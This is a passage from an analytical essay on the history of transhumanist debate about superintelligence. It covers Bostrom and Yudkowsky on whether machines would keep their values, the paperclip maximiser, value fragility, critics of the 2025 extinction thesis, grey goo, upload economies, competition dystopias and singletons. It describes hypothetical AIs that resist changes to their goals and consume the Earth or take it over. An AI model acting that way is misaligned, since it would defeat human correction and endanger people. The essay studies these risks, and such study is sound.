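The two men argued on the Extropians list that December. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason for wickedness to become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He conceded that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it acted accordingly would depend on how much it cared. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

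Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked Bostrom to define "human". He warned that if the definition was too rigid, the machine might keep people alive and "endlessly screaming" for trillions of years, forbidding them to upload their minds or even to relieve their boredom. He said he would prefer a quick death. Jack Williamson had already explored the problem in *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of their lives and lobotomise those who resist.

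Yudkowsky thought that small errors in the original values would either cancel out or grow, and that if they grew, nobody could predict where a machine would end up. He put the chance that imposed values could lead to paradise at 1 per cent. Even then, people would have to ban enhancing human intelligence or impose the same values on enhanced humans. He thought the need for lasting success with humans too reduced the odds to one in ten thousand. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers and let it work out its own moral obligations.

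Bostrom wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans and let them upload, whether or not that was the moral thing to do. Yudkowsky also objected that doing so would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

Bostrom answered the next day that he doubted a superintelligence would trap people in a bad definition, because it would understand what they had meant by their moral terms. Designers could also add safeguards, such as a rule letting humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. When Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert, Bostrom suggested climbing aboard early and getting into the driver's seat.

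Bostrom's first answer has a weakness that he had pointed out himself. A machine that understands what people meant will do what they meant only if its designers gave it that goal. Bostrom said that designers would also have to give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by their moral system, but neither man knew how to do that. He admitted, with an expletive, that humanity might be finished if designers got it wrong.

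He made the stronger argument on the moral question. Even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, he wrote, people should do it because they want to live, and it was too much to ask them to "engineer our own martyrdom". He added that the universe had enough resources to support a few inefficient humans, and recommended sparing them in case human life turned out to have great moral value. Yudkowsky could have accepted this without giving up his belief in moral truth, since he had admitted that he might be wrong.

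### Extinction without malice

In 1998 Bostrom mentioned only in passing that a superintelligence might get the wrong goals by accident. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) treated such an accident as a way the world could end. He imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It complies by turning the solar system into a giant calculating device, and kills the person who asked.

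The designers mistake a means for an end. They presumably want the answer for some human purpose, and would stop the calculation if it threatened that purpose. But they have made finding the answer the machine's highest goal. More computing power improves its chances, and the machine can make computers out of any matter, including human bodies. The machine never disobeys. Bostrom referred readers to a 2001 draft by Yudkowsky, who by then was working on the problem himself.

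The following year, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave the example that became famous, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It behaves much like the bench-builder of 1998, but Bostrom now explained why anyone would build it. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals.

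Bostrom argued that greater intelligence would not lead a superintelligence to abandon a goal as trivial as making paperclips, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. If it came to love poetry instead, the universe would contain fewer paperclips, so it would resist the change. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with a good goal would resist losing it, just as a real friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you.

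Bostrom limited the argument to machines with one clearly defined top goal. Humans have competing drives that vary with mood and circumstances, and many may have no top goal. He saw this as a reason to build superintelligence with an explicit top goal of friendliness, which it would then protect.

He also kept part of Yudkowsky's earlier hope. He thought a superintelligence would answer moral questions better than people can, to the extent that reasoning can answer them. It could estimate, for instance, what people would conclude if they had more time, memory and intelligence. Its designers would still decide whether it acted on the answer.

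Many earlier fears about machines involved hostility or rivalry. In 1996 Eugene Leitl warned of machines that would devour inhabited planets, and Moravec expected robots to outbid people for matter and energy. Bostrom's calculating device kills people without hostility or rivalry, as a side effect of its task. Bostrom thought humanity was extremely unlikely to die in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability.

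The paperclip maker also passes some of the tests that made other successors seem acceptable. It descends from human technology, it is intelligent, and it might know more about people than they know about themselves, since it would have had to outwit them. The outcome is malignant only because of what the machine values. Yudkowsky had promised that the victims of a superintelligence would accept its reasons if they were clever enough. But the paperclip maker's reason is already easy to understand, and greater intelligence would give its victims no more cause to accept it.

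### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky's views began to shift around 2000, when he started working on how to give a machine a morality. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. If benevolence needs special design features, intelligence alone cannot produce it.

He was slow to accept this. By his later account, he first treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. That let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, while keeping most of his old strategy. He still wanted the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found, to start programming as soon as it had enough money.

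He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that the decisive moment came while he was writing a science-fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that constrained which outcomes could happen, although it neither thought nor evolved. He already knew of two things that produce complicated designs, human intelligence and natural selection, and this third example let him see what they had in common. Each was what he called an optimization process, one that narrows the future to a small region of what is possible.

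He then pictured an AI as a machine that takes in information, uses a model to predict which actions lead to which outcomes, and scores those outcomes with a utility function. It steers towards whatever scores highest. With a different utility function, it would steer somewhere else just as effectively. Facts about morality could make the model more accurate, but they would change the machine's behaviour only if the utility function gave them weight.

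Yudkowsky now saw that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose and filled all the space it could reach with general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". The provisional goals he had recommended in 1998 help explain this. An AI built to become capable before it chooses a purpose will gather things that are useful for almost any purpose. If it never finds one, it keeps gathering them. He had expected such a machine to fail by becoming inert.

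In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates the realisation to late 2002. He had understood for years that he could die, but had believed the future could not be destroyed. Once he accepted that a mistake could kill everyone, he decided to stop planning to build an AI until he knew how to do it safely. He was writing about six years later and warned that he was unsure of the order of events. One commenter remembered the change happening about a year earlier than he did.

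He recalls giving up the third premise. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he explains that he had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that derived a "should" would have to obey it. He still believed that a superintelligence could find out more than people can and that some futures were truly better than others, but he no longer thought that what humans mean by "right" could compel every possible mind.

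Yudkowsky had conceded the main point Bostrom made in December 1998. The two later collaborated on *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011), which devotes a section to keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence.

### Whether human values are fragile

Without the third premise, Yudkowsky's other worry of 1998 became much more serious. He had argued that designers who tried to write down human values would make mistakes, and that the mistakes could grow. His fallback then was to let the machine discover the right values for itself, but now the designers had to get them right.

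Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that any future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive reliably and in detail from human morality. He reasoned that human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one could ruin the rest. For example, a machine that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible hour of experience and repeat it forever.

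Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that his view was provincial, because a galaxy full of alien minds absorbed in their own goals could be a fine place even if no present-day human would like it. He did not disagree. If things went right, he expected an interesting universe that people today could not comprehend. But he thought it would exist only if someone had passed on values such as curiosity to its inhabitants. He did not require *Homo sapiens* to survive, so his good future might contain no more humans than Moravec's.

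One reader noticed that Yudkowsky's own fiction contradicts the claim that a valuable future must inherit human morality. In *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own children, and the humans care what happens to those children although the aliens inherited nothing from human morality. A defender could reply that aliens who evolved in societies might share some human values by coincidence, while a paperclip-making AI would share none. That reply is plausible, but it would mean that inheritance is only one way to get a valuable future.

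The argument may also apply too widely, since no two people have exactly the same values. If a small difference can destroy nearly everything of value, then a future that a superintelligence had optimised for one person's values could look almost worthless to another. People do not usually see each other's lives that way, perhaps because no person has a superintelligence's power to reshape the world. The danger may therefore come less from unfamiliar values than from maximising any single set of values without limit, which is also what puts the future on one of Bostrom's tracks.

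### The case in 2025 and its critics

Yudkowsky's current position is in the title of the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that if people rush to build AI smarter than humans, the most likely result is that it consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity in the process. They do not claim to be certain. They compare the title to shouting a warning at a friend who is about to drink poison, without first mentioning that a doctor might save him. They want the international community to intervene.

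In Bostrom's examples, programmers write down a goal and get it wrong. Yudkowsky now often compares making an AI to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave as many surviving children as they could. Humans have since worked out what selection favours, and most do not organise their lives around it. In the same way, an AI could understand exactly what its makers wanted without sharing their goals.

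Yudkowsky and Soares include a detailed story of extinction in the book, but in *One Extinction Scenario* they explain that it isn't a prediction. Each event may be plausible, but a story with many events is unlikely to come true as written. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance, all ten will happen only about 11 per cent of the time. They are more confident about the ending because they think many different paths lead to extinction. This argument is legitimate, but it depends on showing that most of those paths share two features: an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity, and values that give it no reason to spare people.

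Some critics dispute the claim about values by reviving the premise that Yudkowsky gave up. *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem*, a 2025 forum post about an article from the institute Yudkowsky founded, states that self-improvement "necessarily leads" to what its author calls Superwisdom, not to a superintelligence whose goal is human extinction. But Bostrom's calculating device does not have that goal either. A mind could become wiser about consequences and still keep calculating, so the critic would have to show that a machine must come to care about people as it improves.

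A better objection is to the claim that a machine will keep its goals. Commenting on *My Naturalistic Awakening* in 2008, a reader called Roko denied that every mind is an optimisation process and said he had seen no evidence that minds tend to become optimisation processes when they modify themselves. He gave the example of a tiny program that alternates forever between two states. Another commenter replied that such a program maximises alternation. Roko answered that anyone who allows this can describe every possible agent as a maximiser, so the description predicts nothing. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers.

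The objection is relevant to machines that acquire their goals through training, since they may end up with a jumble of drives, as people do. Bostrom's paperclip argument would then not apply to them directly. But a jumble of drives would not guarantee kindness, and it would also remove Bostrom's reason for expecting a friendly machine to stay friendly.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that the machines will become powerful enough. Klainerman (2026) wrote *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* a month after OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He accepts that machines will increasingly beat people at tasks long used to measure intelligence. But he thinks they improve only against objectives that humans supply, such as winning a game or writing faster code, and he asks what objective could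 have led a machine to discover calculus. He compares self-sustaining improvement to the attempt to create life in a laboratory. Chemists can make many parts of a cell but have not been able to get them to sustain one another.

Klainerman may be right that no system yet improves itself without human help. That would be a serious problem for Good's original forecast of an intelligence explosion, but less of one for Yudkowsky and Soares. Human engineers could keep supplying new ideas until a machine was dangerous, and the machine could overpower people without inventing anything as original as calculus. Klainerman himself notes that one current system, AlphaEvolve, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on.

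Perhaps the most hopeful objection is that a machine might not need to care about people very much to spare them. Bostrom observed in 2003 that if superintelligence brought vast enough benefits, even a tiny share of them would guarantee each person a very long and very good life. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine with the resources of the solar system would give up almost nothing by sparing the planet. A machine that wanted only paperclips would still not spare it, because it could make more paperclips by using the Earth too. But a machine with a jumble of drives might have picked up a slight fondness for people from the human writing it learned from, and that might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such outcomes very unlikely, and think most of them would still be catastrophic for the people who survived.

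## Competition, coexistence and the loss of what people value

Machines that cared slightly about people might spare the Earth, but they could then lose out to machines that didn't. Leaving a planet alone means giving up some matter and energy, so a rival that gives up nothing can grow slightly faster. Competition could therefore ruin the future even if nobody attacked humanity and no programmer gave a machine the wrong goals. Several early transhumanists took this danger seriously, while others expected humans to keep living alongside the machines.

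### Grey goo

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gives the simplest example of competition won by something nobody would want to win. Drexler imagined that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that eat anything might spread on the wind like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. These replicators would beat natural life only by making more copies of themselves, and Drexler thought they might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass".

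In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) tried to quantify the danger of "ecophagy", which means eating the environment. He estimated that the smallest machine able to digest living matter and copy itself would have about 70 million atoms and might need 100 seconds to make a copy. If nothing slowed them down, a single machine and its copies could convert the carbon in every living thing on Earth in about two hours (7,600 seconds). Rocks would be fairly safe, because they contain too little energy to power the machines.

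Machines drifting on the wind would also need about a month to spread around the globe from one place, although releasing them at a million places could cut that to 40 minutes. The designs of the time needed more sulphur than living tissue contains, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Heat is the most useful limit for anyone trying to stop the machines. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them gives off energy, so fast goo would be hot and easy to detect. Freitas calculated that goo would take about 20 months to finish if it worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which is close to the smallest rise that climate scientists would notice immediately. He concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond. He also thought such machines would be so hard to design that they were very unlikely to appear purely by accident.

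Hal Finney, in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities. But Finney thought the 20-month scenario made no sense, because people would almost certainly notice the goo at some point. Peter McCluskey questioned the assumption that all the waste heat would hold the goo back.

Drexler himself later played down the danger of runaway replicators. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented as a response to an exaggerated fear. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), factories could manufacture with atomic precision on a large scale without self-replicating machines, so nobody had a practical need to build dangerous ones.

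Goo would also need an accident or a malicious designer to start it, but Robin Hanson had already described how people acting freely and in their own interests could set off a similar selection process.

### Hanson's upload economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson supposes that people learn to run copies of human brains, called uploads, on computers before they can write a human-level AI. Uploads could work for a living, and anyone who wanted another skilled worker could copy an existing upload. The copy would need no childhood or training, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them.

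In his main example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who practises contract law. She might well accept if she expects the copy to find life worth living on what it can earn. Suppose, using invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that a computer and its power cost $5,000, and that she would consider life worthwhile on an income of $6,000. A copy would earn far more than it needs, so she agrees, and she might do so even if the copy had to start life in debt for its hardware. The copy then reasons in the same way. Each new lawyer pushes fees down a little, and the copying stops only when lawyers earn about $6,000.

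Most uploads might refuse to make copies of themselves to work for low wages. Hanson's argument still holds if a few are willing, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Copies of whichever uploads would work for the least could make up a large part of the legal profession, and lawyers who wanted more money would have to find other work. Uploads could train for those other jobs too. Hanson thought that if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job.

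He also expected people's values to change. In recent centuries wealth has grown faster than population, partly because children take so long to raise. Natural selection has had little time to favour people who want as many descendants as possible. Copying would make selection much faster, and a copy would inherit its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits its parents'. Investors might speed selection up further by lending to capable people with extreme or pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay.

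Attitudes to death would change as well. A copy that ran out of money might lose its computer. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who saw this as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their experiences since they were last copied. Children would usually be a bad investment, and selection would not favour making copies for fun, because uploads who did so would run out of money. In the long run, selection would favour whatever brought the highest return, including any leisure that paid for itself, and eliminate the "frills" that did not.

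Hanson did not consider this a catastrophe. Total wealth would rise, and people who stayed biological could own shares in the firms that lent to uploads, stop working and still get richer. The copies would be poor, but their originals would have preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of having children. Hanson advised people who did not want to be copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

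Such a lineage would survive only as long as others respected its property. Hanson compared an upload revolt to short people killing all the tall people, which they don't do because blond people might be the next target and because some of their best friends are tall. He knew that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary humans.

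Coexistence would be difficult if humans and uploads lived at different speeds. Hanson described an upload with a body seven millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times faster than a human. If uploads like that ran the economy, a woman who retired on her shares at forty and died at ninety would need them to honour her property rights for 13,000 years of their own experience, far longer than any human legal system has lasted.

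### Bostrom's two dystopias

Nick Bostrom went further in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argued against the comfortable belief that evolution tends to produce higher and more worthwhile forms of life, and described two ways it could instead eliminate everything people care about while still producing intelligence and complexity.

In the first scenario, technicians learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more and spread. An upload who is bad at arithmetic hires an arithmetic module. Later she hires one to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that examines her goals and manages her affairs. Some uploads enjoy doing their own thinking, as some people enjoy knitting their own jumpers. These uploads are less efficient than those who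 buy what they need, and over time they disappear.

Hans Moravec had also expected uploads to replace parts of themselves to keep up with AIs, but he thought the result would still be a mind, whereas Bostrom's outsourcers might end up without one. If neither the modules nor any combination of them is conscious, the world could be full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, yet contain no one whose welfare matters.

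Whether this could happen depends on what consciousness does. If complex planning requires a mind that brings its information together in one place, and any such mind has to be conscious, competition would preserve consciousness because it is useful. If consciousness is only how human brains happen to do this planning, a more efficient method could replace it. Nobody knows which is true. The change would also be hard to detect, because an upload that had outsourced all its mental functions could still use a language module to describe its feelings.

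*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) repeats Bostrom's scenario and adds a similar one about AIs. AIs that respect human life and property might lose to AIs without such constraints, which would then recycle human settlements for raw materials. The essay compares the winners to Spiegelman's monsters, named after the biologist Sol Spiegelman. In the 1960s, he put genetic material from a virus into a test tube with everything it needed to multiply, then repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. The strands no longer had to infect a cell, and shorter ones copied faster. After 74 transfers, they had lost more than four-fifths of their length.

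In Bostrom's second scenario, everyone remains conscious but does nothing except work. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing and conversation because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. These tastes may not be useful in the future. The most successful minds might spend all their time on intense, repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

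Future minds might keep some of the activities that people value if they also needed to impress one another. People often use art and play to show off. Brilliant dancing, for example, is hard to fake, so a brilliant dancer is probably healthy. But Bostrom pointed out that future minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities, such as letting a trusted inspector examine them.

Minds that only work would not necessarily be unhappy. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns readers not to project their own feelings onto such a worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their loved ones again, but a mind that competition has selected for the job might feel differently. By Hanson's reasoning, selection would favour workers who value their lives even when life is hard.

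Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain would have much less reason to object to Bostrom's second scenario if the workers were content. Bostrom's objection is strongest for people who value love and art for their own sake, and who therefore think a contented mind without them has lost something important.

### Ten per cent and nine per cent

A mind that uses only a little of its resources for enjoyment would still be at a disadvantage. Suppose two populations start at the same size. The first puts everything it can into growth and expands by 10 per cent in each period. The second uses some of its resources for enjoyment and expands by 9 per cent. After *n* periods, the size of the second as a fraction of the first is (1.09 ÷ 1.10)ⁿ. The last column of the table shows what happens if there is only room for a million individuals, divided between the two populations in the same ratio.

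| Periods | Second population as a percentage of the first | Second population if there is room for one million in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 286,000 |
| 500 | 1.04 | 10,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 108 |
| 1,500 | 0.0001 | 1 |

After 500 periods the second population is about 1 per cent the size of the first. If space is unlimited, however, it has also grown by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸, so vastly more individuals are enjoying themselves than at the start. Most people would not call this a catastrophe for the second population. It dies out only if it competes with the first for something scarce.

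No population can keep growing by a fixed percentage forever. Even colonists who spread through space at the speed of light fill a sphere whose volume grows only with the cube of time. Space would therefore eventually become scarce, and the outcome would then depend on the property rules. If space ran out after 100 periods and everyone kept what they already had, the second population would keep about 29 per cent of it indefinitely. If the faster growers could outbid the second population for space, or take it, the decline in the last column would continue.

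The model also assumes that enjoyment never raises productivity enough to make up for the resources it uses, although rested people often work better than exhausted ones. It assumes that each generation has exactly the tastes of the one before and that nobody switches groups. Copying uploads could make inheritance nearly that exact, but in human history the children of misers have often been spendthrifts.

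The second population could also postpone its enjoyment, growing by 10 per cent for 500 periods and then spending what it had saved, so that it was never at a disadvantage while growing. But it would have to keep valuing fun through 500 periods without any. It would also need secure property by the time it stopped growing, or rivals that were still growing would overtake it then.

### The singleton

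Bostrom's remedy was to change which kinds of life succeed. In the example, a tax that cut the first population's growth rate by one percentage point would keep the two populations the same size while it lasted. A society might also subsidise minds that live well, or forbid some kinds of mind.

One country could not do this alone, because the tax would slow its economy and other countries would outgrow it. The rules would have to apply to everyone with the means to expand, including anyone who left for another star. Bostrom therefore thought that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. By Bostrom's definition, it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone shared, if the code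 included effective means of enforcement.

The singleton could allow any amount of competition that did not threaten what people value, and he did not intend it to manage everyone's life. But even in this limited role, it would need to detect and stop rule-breakers anywhere, and whoever controlled that power could use it for other things.

People can sometimes flee a badly governed country, and its neighbours can see what went wrong, but a singleton has no neighbours. Since it can prevent all threats to its supremacy, it could suppress reformers as easily as it restrained the fastest-growing minds. An honest mistake about which activities are valuable could also last forever, putting the future on one of the tracks Bostrom described in 1998.

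People could lose everything they value under either competition or a singleton. With competition, the loss would be gradual, and there might be time to notice and respond. A singleton could protect everything people value completely, or destroy it with one bad decision. This risk is a reason to delay creating one, but once colonists had left at nearly the speed of light, nobody could catch them to enforce the rules.

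Anders Sandberg doubted that anyone could gain that much control through technology alone. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, he considered "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Such a technology would have to be nearly impossible to stop, even by hiding from it or infiltrating the organisation that owned it. Its owner would need to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project, and willing to use the technology even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

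Nuclear weapons failed this test, since the United States could not stop other countries from building their own. Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would probably fail it too, because many groups would be working on them and early prototypes would exist. If he was right, a conqueror is less likely, but so is a single power strong enough to limit competition. Humanity would then have to form a singleton by agreement or live with the competition that worried Bostrom.

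### Work, trade and time

Max More expected superintelligent machines to join the human economy instead of replacing it. He wrote for the same symposium, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need money, laboratories and the cooperation of companies and people, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before becoming noticeably more productive, because they first had to reorganise how they worked.

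This is a good reason to doubt that machines could transform the world overnight, and a slower change would give people time to make rules. But a small disadvantage still adds up when change is gradual. In the example, the second population falls to half the size of the first after about 76 periods, without any dramatic event.

More's argument also relies on machines continuing to need humans. A firm whose machines wait for slow human partners has good reason to find faster partners. The novelist Gregory Benford had suggested that superhumans would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities, and Vernor Vinge replied that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

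Sandberg offered a reason for them to go on trading anyway. By the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 computer chips or bake 50 loaves, while a man can make one chip or bake two loaves. For each loaf it bakes, the machine makes two fewer chips. If it buys bread from the man at one chip a loaf, it saves a chip on every loaf, and he earns two chips an hour instead of one.

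The law guarantees that the man has something worth selling, but not that he can live on what he earns. The machine will never pay him more than two chips a loaf, or four chips an hour. If other machines would pay five chips an hour for the land and energy that keep him alive, he cannot outbid them, so he can survive only if he already owns that land and energy. Something similar happened to horses. Between 1920 and 1960 the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million to about 3 million, because a tractor did more work for what it cost to run.

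Sandberg made his point about groups of people with different levels of technology, and it is more convincing for them. A poor country's workers usually need no more land and food than a rich country's do, and they can learn to use the new technology. Sandberg also expected advanced groups to gain by teaching others, who would become better customers. But a human who learned everything a machine could teach would still need food and space for a human body, unless he uploaded his mind and entered Hanson's economy.

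### A separate place for humans

People would not have to keep up with machines that had no interest in what people need. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who also took part in the symposium, objected to the assumption that a superintelligent machine would seize control of everything humans care about. He noted that Richard Feynman, one of the most brilliant physicists of his time, never ran for president. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and machines might likewise occupy a niche where people hardly compete with them. People might even use the machines, as they have used the mould that produces penicillin.

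Vinge found this plausible. He wrote that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our part of the universe. This is a serious problem for Nielsen's argument. If there are many kinds of machine, it is not enough for most of them to want to live elsewhere, because a few that could use the Earth might multiply until they filled it.

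A comparison that Finney (1998) made on the Extropians list suggests that humans might cope even then. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people without understanding them, because they can predict the few things about human behaviour that matter to them. Finney was arguing only that people could understand something of posthumans, and the comparison is less encouraging about human survival. Cockroaches are small, breed quickly and live on scraps, and people have tried hard to get rid of them. Large, slow-breeding animals like us have done much worse around humans.

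Moravec proposed giving humans a place of their own. In his scenario, as Vinge described it, old-style humans get the Earth and "hardball competition" prevails elsewhere. Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, called the competitors in space "Exes", post-biological minds with bodies like giant robotic bushes. The people on Earth would retire comfortably, but The Futurist (1999) reported that Moravec also thought they might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

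Moravec's arrangement would take few of the Exes' resources, but someone would have to guard the Earth, because even one machine could gain by taking its matter when all the others were happy to leave it alone. The guards would have to keep such machines out however fierce the competition in space became. They would be spending resources on protecting people, so they would be at the same disadvantage as the 9 per cent population unless everyone else had to contribute. A singleton could force everyone to contribute, but without one the guards would eventually become too weak to protect the Earth.

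Moravec thought robots would seldom go to war with each other because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces", as quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions. That might deter an attack on a strong opponent, but retired humans who had left all their work to robots could hardly fight back. Moravec did not expect the reserve to be permanent, since the future he described to Platt ends with the machines in space taking over the Earth.

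## How the scenarios were classified

By the late 1990s transhumanists had described many futures that could not all come true, and several of them tried to classify the scenarios. Their criteria were what "Singularity" meant, how likely each future was and which technology would bring it about. In 2002 Nick Bostrom classified the scenarios by what humanity would lose, and his was the only scheme meant to separate bad futures from good ones.

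### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Anders Sandberg thought people's minds tended to cave in when they faced the idea of a Singularity, so he took the idea apart. The science writer Damien Broderick, who called the event "the Spike", passed on Sandberg's three meanings in his comment for Robin Hanson's 1998 symposium:

- **Transcension:** people change, by augmentation or uploading, into something more than human that nobody can now know.
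- **Inflexion point:** progress follows an S-shaped curve, and this is where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to level off.
- **Prediction horizon:** after this date, people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens.

The inflexion point and prediction horizon definitions don't depend on whether humans survive. Progress could pass its inflexion point with no humans alive, if machines were making the progress by then. A prediction horizon is a limit on what an observer can foresee, whether the outcome is good or bad for people. Transcension does concern what happens to people, since they enter the new state themselves. But someone who rejects the pattern view of identity would think that anyone who uploaded had died, so two observers could watch the same event and disagree about whether it was a Transcension.

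Bostrom also found three ideas in the word "Singularity": very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability. It was unclear whether the word would still apply if the first two arrived but people could predict what would follow. He considered this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past each other.

Early transhumanists never agreed on how to classify Singularity scenarios. *Models of Singularity* (2011) lists accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and the prediction horizon among the meanings of "Singularity" in use. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the word for the intelligence explosion and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 division of the subject into three schools: accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion. These lists sort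 Singularities by cause, speed or predictability, and a future without people could fall under any heading.

Yudkowsky had already suggested why there were so many meanings. In September 1998 he sent the Extropians list a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which each man sees the Singularity in terms of his profession. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, sees his models break down. Eric Drexler sees complete control over matter, and Hanson, an economist, sees growth at a rapid but knowable pace. Yudkowsky included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who exalts the Singularity because he loves intelligence.

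### Whether anyone can see past it

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* had described the event as a point "where our models must be discarded". Sandberg complained that this idea ended too many discussions. Somebody would announce that nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Sandberg considered Transcension the most dangerous of his three meanings because it was the most overwhelming. He also thought that people who saw the event as destiny would feel helpless.

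Hanson repeated the complaint to Vinge directly. He wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for a great many intelligent people. He added that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to think past the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

Bostrom pointed out that if people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they cannot know how their actions now will affect it, so they have no reason to try to make it go well. A programmer choosing between two designs for a machine, for example, could not expect one to lead to a better outcome than the other.

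This follows only if the ignorance is complete. Suppose people survive in 40 per cent of the futures that might follow from one design and in 30 per cent of those that might follow from another. The programmer should choose the first, even without knowing how the survivors would live. Michael Nielsen made a similar point about the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone with the available information could give it a very high probability.

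Nielsen also thought people could rule out some futures. Even a dominant machine probably could not send signals faster than light, and computer scientists had proved that no efficient method can solve certain problems. Such limits on a machine's abilities are little help in predicting its goals. Bostrom's claim that its builders would choose its values was more useful for that, if he was right that the values would last.

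In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom later observed that arguments about climate change, nuclear waste and population policy already rely on unstated assumptions about the long-term future. For example, where a government buries nuclear waste depends on what it assumes about the people who will live there later, even if it refuses to make forecasts. Bostrom acknowledged that predictions about technology and society are notoriously unreliable, and that some people had proposed giving them up.

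Vinge still felt intuitively that humans would not understand superhuman minds, but he found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He also enjoyed speculating about such minds, and wrote that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff. People would then have time to act on their conclusions, whereas for a hard takeoff they would have to do the same thinking in advance because they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

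Some members of the list preferred to call the Singularity a horizon, which nobody ever reaches. Michael Lorrey argued that as people became more intelligent they would see further ahead, so the Singularity would always lie in the future. Vinge replied that a horizon seems the wrong metaphor for a change as large as a four-cell embryo growing into a child, even if someone could describe the child as an enhanced version of those cells. He thought "horizon" also implied that the same individual persists throughout, which becomes doubtful when change is large or fast enough.

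Vinge's reply is a good one. It makes the dispute about forecasting partly a dispute about survival, because the horizon recedes only for people who get through the transition without dying or changing into someone else.

### Sorting by assumptions, odds and routes

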